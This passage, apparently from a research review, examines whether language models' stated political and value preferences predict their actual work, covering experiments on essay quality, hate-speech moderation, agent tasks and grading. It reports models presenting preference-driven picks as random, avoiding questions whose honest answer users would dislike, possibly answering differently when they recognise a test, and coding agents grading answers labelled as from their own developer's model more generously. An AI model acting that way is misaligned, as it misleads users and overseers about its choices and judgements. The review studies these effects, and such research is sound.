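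Finally, the models did longer tasks as agents, with access to a web search tool and a computer. The tasks were general research problems from the GAIA benchmark and security challenges from the Cybench benchmark. The researchers compared success rates only for each model's five favourite and five least favourite entities, and found no significant difference for any model.

This test could easily have missed a small effect, as Slama and colleagues acknowledge. Each model made 800 attempts at the security challenges, 400 for each group of entities. If a model succeeded 80% of the time and its attempts were independent, the difference between groups would have a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The test would then have a good chance of detecting only a true difference of about 8 points or more, and C's difference on the reading test was 0.6 points.

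### Offering a model an outcome it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a similar test that did include countries and political policies. They used the method behind the "exchange rates between lives" to infer which outcomes seven models preferred, and the fitted preferences correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about an experiment of this kind, reports that models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than people from Western Europe.

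The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a given nationality from terminal illness. For each of 8,400 comparisons, a model wrote one text for an outcome it ranked highly and one for an outcome it ranked low. Three model judges picked the better text without seeing the outcomes.

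The researchers also tested whether anything in the prompt could change the quality of the work. Without that check, a finding of equal quality could mean that the judges couldn't tell good texts from bad ones.

| Text that the judges compared | With | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less-preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
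| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

Offering a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. The uncertainty range, 48.7% to 53.6%, allows only a small average effect. Larger differences in preference didn't help either, nor did letting the models reason before writing an essay. The models did improve when told to try harder, so a ceiling on quality doesn't explain the result.

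Zhou and Ackerman's result is good evidence against the idea that a model works harder to save people from countries it ranks highly, but it is less relevant to national slant. In their test, the country was an incentive unrelated to the essay, whereas in Chupilkin's experiment Russia was a supporter of the policy the model rated. Negative associations with Russia could lower that rating even if the model has no motive to help or harm anyone. A test that uses countries as incentives would not detect this kind of bias.

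### From partisan text to content moderation

The best-known attempt to trace political leaning through to a practical task is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), which predates most current chatbots. The team started with RoBERTa, a small 2019 model that developers adapt for tasks such as classifying text. They trained four copies further on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit. They then trained each copy to detect hate speech and misinformation using the same labelled examples, so that the copies differed only in the partisan text they had been trained on.

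The left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score on the Political Compass from 2.97 to -3.03, though most other shifts were small. Overall accuracy in detecting hate speech hardly changed, ranging from 88.3% to 88.8% across the four copies on the main dataset. The differences were larger when the researchers separated the posts by the group they attacked, as these percentage scores show.

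| Extra training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men | Christians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 87.8 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 89.6 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 87.7 |

Feng and colleagues report that copies trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting it against white people. The right-leaning copies also tended to do better when the target was men, but the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts had the lowest score for that group. When detecting misinformation, the left-leaning copies were stricter with right-leaning outlets and missed more from outlets such as CNN and the New York Times,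 while the right-leaning copies did the opposite.

Only the extra training text differed between the copies, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that partisan text can change how a model moderates content. It can't establish that a compass score predicts those changes, because the same text affected both the score and the classifier, and four copies of one model are too few to tell whether larger shifts on the compass went with larger shifts in moderation. The partisan text could also have taught the copies different facts and slang about each group, which would affect detection regardless of the model's stance.

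Debevc and colleagues studied the same question with the eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models from their compass experiment. They used persona prompts instead of training the models on partisan text. The models classified 13,320 posts by whether each was hate speech against a given group. The posts were divided equally among ten groups, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples for each. The researchers used 300 prompt variations per model and persona.

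Personas had a small effect on hate-speech detection compared with the model's size and the group under attack, but the same kind of prompt had a large effect on the questionnaire. The largest Gemma model leaned libertarian in 70% of its answers on social issues without a persona and in 94% with a libertarian-left persona. An instruction can therefore change what a model says about politics much more than how it classifies posts.

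The models also judged whether the sentiment toward the subject of a debate topic was positive or negative. Agreement was highest with no persona or a centrist one. The test had only 30 topics, five of them economic, which is too few to support conclusions about particular policy areas. Debevc and colleagues conclude that the effects depend on the task and dataset, and that a quadrant of the compass doesn't correspond to any one kind of bias in practical work.

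A persona also differs from a default stance. The prompt to play a libertarian socialist gives the model a clear reason to change its answers about politics but a much weaker reason to mislabel a hateful post. A model's default lean might affect its work either more or less than an assigned one does.

### How the format can create a gap

The answers a model is allowed to give can affect whether it looks consistent. Mahajan and colleagues found that many models' stated values matched their choices in dilemmas much better when only the value questions allowed neutral answers. The match largely disappeared when the dilemmas allowed them too.

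The noise formula helps to explain this. When a model must choose between two values it ranks about equally, its answer is close to random. Letting it reply "equal" or "depends" removes many of these answers and makes the stated ranking more reliable. In the dilemmas, neutral replies are so common that few choices remain, and the ranking based on them is mostly noise. But the better match covers only preferences strong enough for the model to express when it could have stayed neutral.

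The format also determined whether more capable models appeared more consistent. Mahajan and colleagues had a general capability score for 16 of their models. Capability and consistency had a rank correlation of 0.58 when only the stated side allowed neutral answers. When both sides forced a choice, the correlation was -0.2, which isn't distinguishable from zero.

They then tried to bring each model's choices closer to its own ranking of the 16 values by putting that ranking into the system prompt before presenting the dilemmas. This rarely helped, and it made the Claude models less consistent. A ranking that puts truthfulness above privacy may be too vague to settle a case where a small lie would prevent a serious breach of privacy. Political principles have the same limitation. A model that ranks equality above economic freedom could still oppose a particular wealth tax because it would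 be hard to collect.

Gu and colleagues report some of the largest gaps. They put 23 general questions to models, each in ten paraphrases, then presented related scenarios in separate sessions. For each question they calculated

deviation = | share of scenario choices that follow a principle - share of general answers that endorse it |

The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that endorsed a principle 90% of the time and followed it 53% of the time would have a deviation of 0.37.

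Some of this deviation is noise. A deviation can't be negative, so random errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. If the true share were 50% on both sides and each estimate came from ten answers, the average deviation would be about 0.18 by chance alone.

Some of the questions also don't match their scenarios. One is whether people put physical attractiveness ahead of financial success when choosing a partner. In the scenario, the model plays Peter or Kate and picks between two dates. A model could answer that most people care more about looks and still choose the richer date for Kate without being inconsistent. A political version of this mistake would be asking whether voters care about immigration and treating the answer as the model's own view of immigration.

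### Choices that the model has to carry out

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that Gu and colleagues' scenarios are hypothetical and so don't reveal preferences. For example, a model may say that a self-driving car should swerve, but it isn't controlling a car. Their own study therefore required 20 models to perform whichever task they chose. The models picked between shorter and longer versions of a task, between two questions from users, and between two pieces of professional work.

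Models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably find unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's score by 310 Elo points, so a model would choose an otherwise similar question without it about 86% of the time. All 20 models were also less likely to choose requests for ethical judgements. Political questions often have both features, but a chatbot's users don't offer it an easier question instead. The reluctance might appear as hedging or vagueness, which this experiment didn't measure.

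The study has no matching set of stated answers, so it can't show whether models misreport their preferences. It is also unclear whether having to do the chosen task makes a model's choice more revealing. A person who picks a dull job has to spend the afternoon doing it, so they have a reason to choose carefully. Nobody knows whether sorting 160 words is a comparable burden for a model. The models named their choice on the first line, before starting work, so the choice may not differ much from an ordinary stated answer. A tester could check by offering the same pairs with and without the requirement to do the work.

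One experiment in *Value Leakage* compared models' stated preferences with their choices. The researchers asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred. Giving them a tool that returned the current time, which they could have used to make a random choice, didn't remove the bias. The models mostly presented their picks as random.

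This is better evidence than the donation advice that a preference influences behaviour, because the user had asked for a choice in which preferences should play no part. To apply the same method to politics, a tester could ask a model to choose at random which of two parties' manifestos to summarise first, then check whether its choices follow its stated ratings of the parties.

### Why answers and behaviour might differ

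One explanation is that models describe themselves in generic terms. A model that says it is honest, balanced and without political opinions may be repeating what post-training taught it about assistants in general. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues cite Huang and others (2026), who found that different models' stated values agreed almost perfectly, far more than people's do, although the models often behaved differently from what they had reported. If every model describes itself the same way, the descriptions can't predict which model's op-eds will lean further left.

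Generic self-description can't explain all the failures, though. Zhou and Ackerman had models choose between concrete outcomes rather than describe themselves, and they used each one's own ranking. Those rankings still didn't predict the quality of each model's writing.

Models may also recognise a questionnaire as a test, and might answer it more carefully than a request for an op-ed, which usually doesn't look like one. If this caused the gap, hiding the questions inside ordinary requests should shrink it. Debevc and colleagues found that telling a model it was taking a political test usually moved its score slightly toward the centre, which suggests that recognition had a small effect in the models they used. Slama and colleagues list recognition as a possible problem but don't know how it would have changed their results. Their prompt in which a lottery winner demands a one-word answer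 doesn't look much like a typical request either, so their models could have recognised both halves of the experiment as tests.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful suppresses the effect of preferences on performance. This fits their results well. Training rewards a model for answering a reading question correctly, regardless of who benefits, but a model giving donation advice can follow its preference and still be helpful because there is no correct answer. Zhou and Ackerman's models likewise responded strongly to a request for more effort and hardly at all to the prize.

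Slama and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A proper test would require versions of one model that have the same preferences but different amounts of helpfulness training.

Another possibility is that models have no stable preference. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), a Federal Reserve study, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues had models divide money between themselves and another player. Most favoured equal splits, but changing the framing, for example by hiding the social context, reliably moved them toward taking more. The models were more averse to inequality than people usually are in such games. By contrast, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no concern for inequality in both simple one-off choices and strategic games. Different models and tasks may explain the conflict, but one would also expect it if the preference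 depended on how the researcher asked.

Experiments with rankings found more consistency. Slama and colleagues got nearly the same order of entities from two methods, and Zhou and Ackerman could predict most of the choices they had held back. Models therefore seem to have fairly stable rankings of concrete things and less stable positions on abstract principles, where much depends on the details of the case. Political questionnaires usually cover both. A rating of a named party may carry over to other tasks better than agreement with a slogan about freedom, although none of these experiments compared the two directly.

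### Can a questionnaire predict what an agent does?

An agent works through a task in many steps, reading files, using tools and reacting to the results. A critic could argue that we can't learn anything about this behaviour from questionnaires. A model's output depends on everything in its context, and the context at the fiftieth step of a research task is very different from a questionnaire item with a statement about tax and four options.

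*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* takes the more moderate position that researchers should not assume a model's simple choices predict its strategic behaviour, even though economists have found that they do in people. The results support this caution, since the models gave more weight to the other player's payoff and to the environment in one-off choices than in strategic games.

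The critic's argument is too strong as a general rule. It would apply almost as well to donation advice, refusals and random picks, which also look quite different from the questions that measured the preferences, yet stated answers predicted behaviour in all three. A change of context can weaken the link between stated answers and behaviour, but testers have to measure by how much.

There is little evidence on whether models' stated preferences predict what they do as agents on long tasks. Slama and colleagues found no effect but had little chance of detecting a small one. An exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage* found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. In another of its experiments, coding agents graded answers that all came from the same model but carried different labels. Anthropic's agent gave higher grades to answers labelled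 as coming from an older Anthropic model than to those labelled as OpenAI's. OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two datasets. The researchers inferred these preferences from the grades, so the experiment doesn't show that a questionnaire would have predicted them. CrowdStrike's tests of code for politically sensitive clients also didn't include stated answers to compare with the code.

Where the predictions succeeded, the task either called for a judgement close to the one in the original question or left the model free to choose between acceptable answers. If this pattern holds, a model's answer about taxing the rich is more likely to predict whether it advises an undecided voter to support a wealth tax than whether it writes worse code for a group that campaigns against one.

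Slama and colleagues' design could test this with few changes. A model would rank 40 policies, advise users in separate conversations on which of two to support, and then do research tasks for campaigns on each side. The research tasks would require many attempts. If the model succeeded on about 80% of them, it would take about 2,800 attempts for each group of campaigns to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points, seven times as many as the 400 in the security test.
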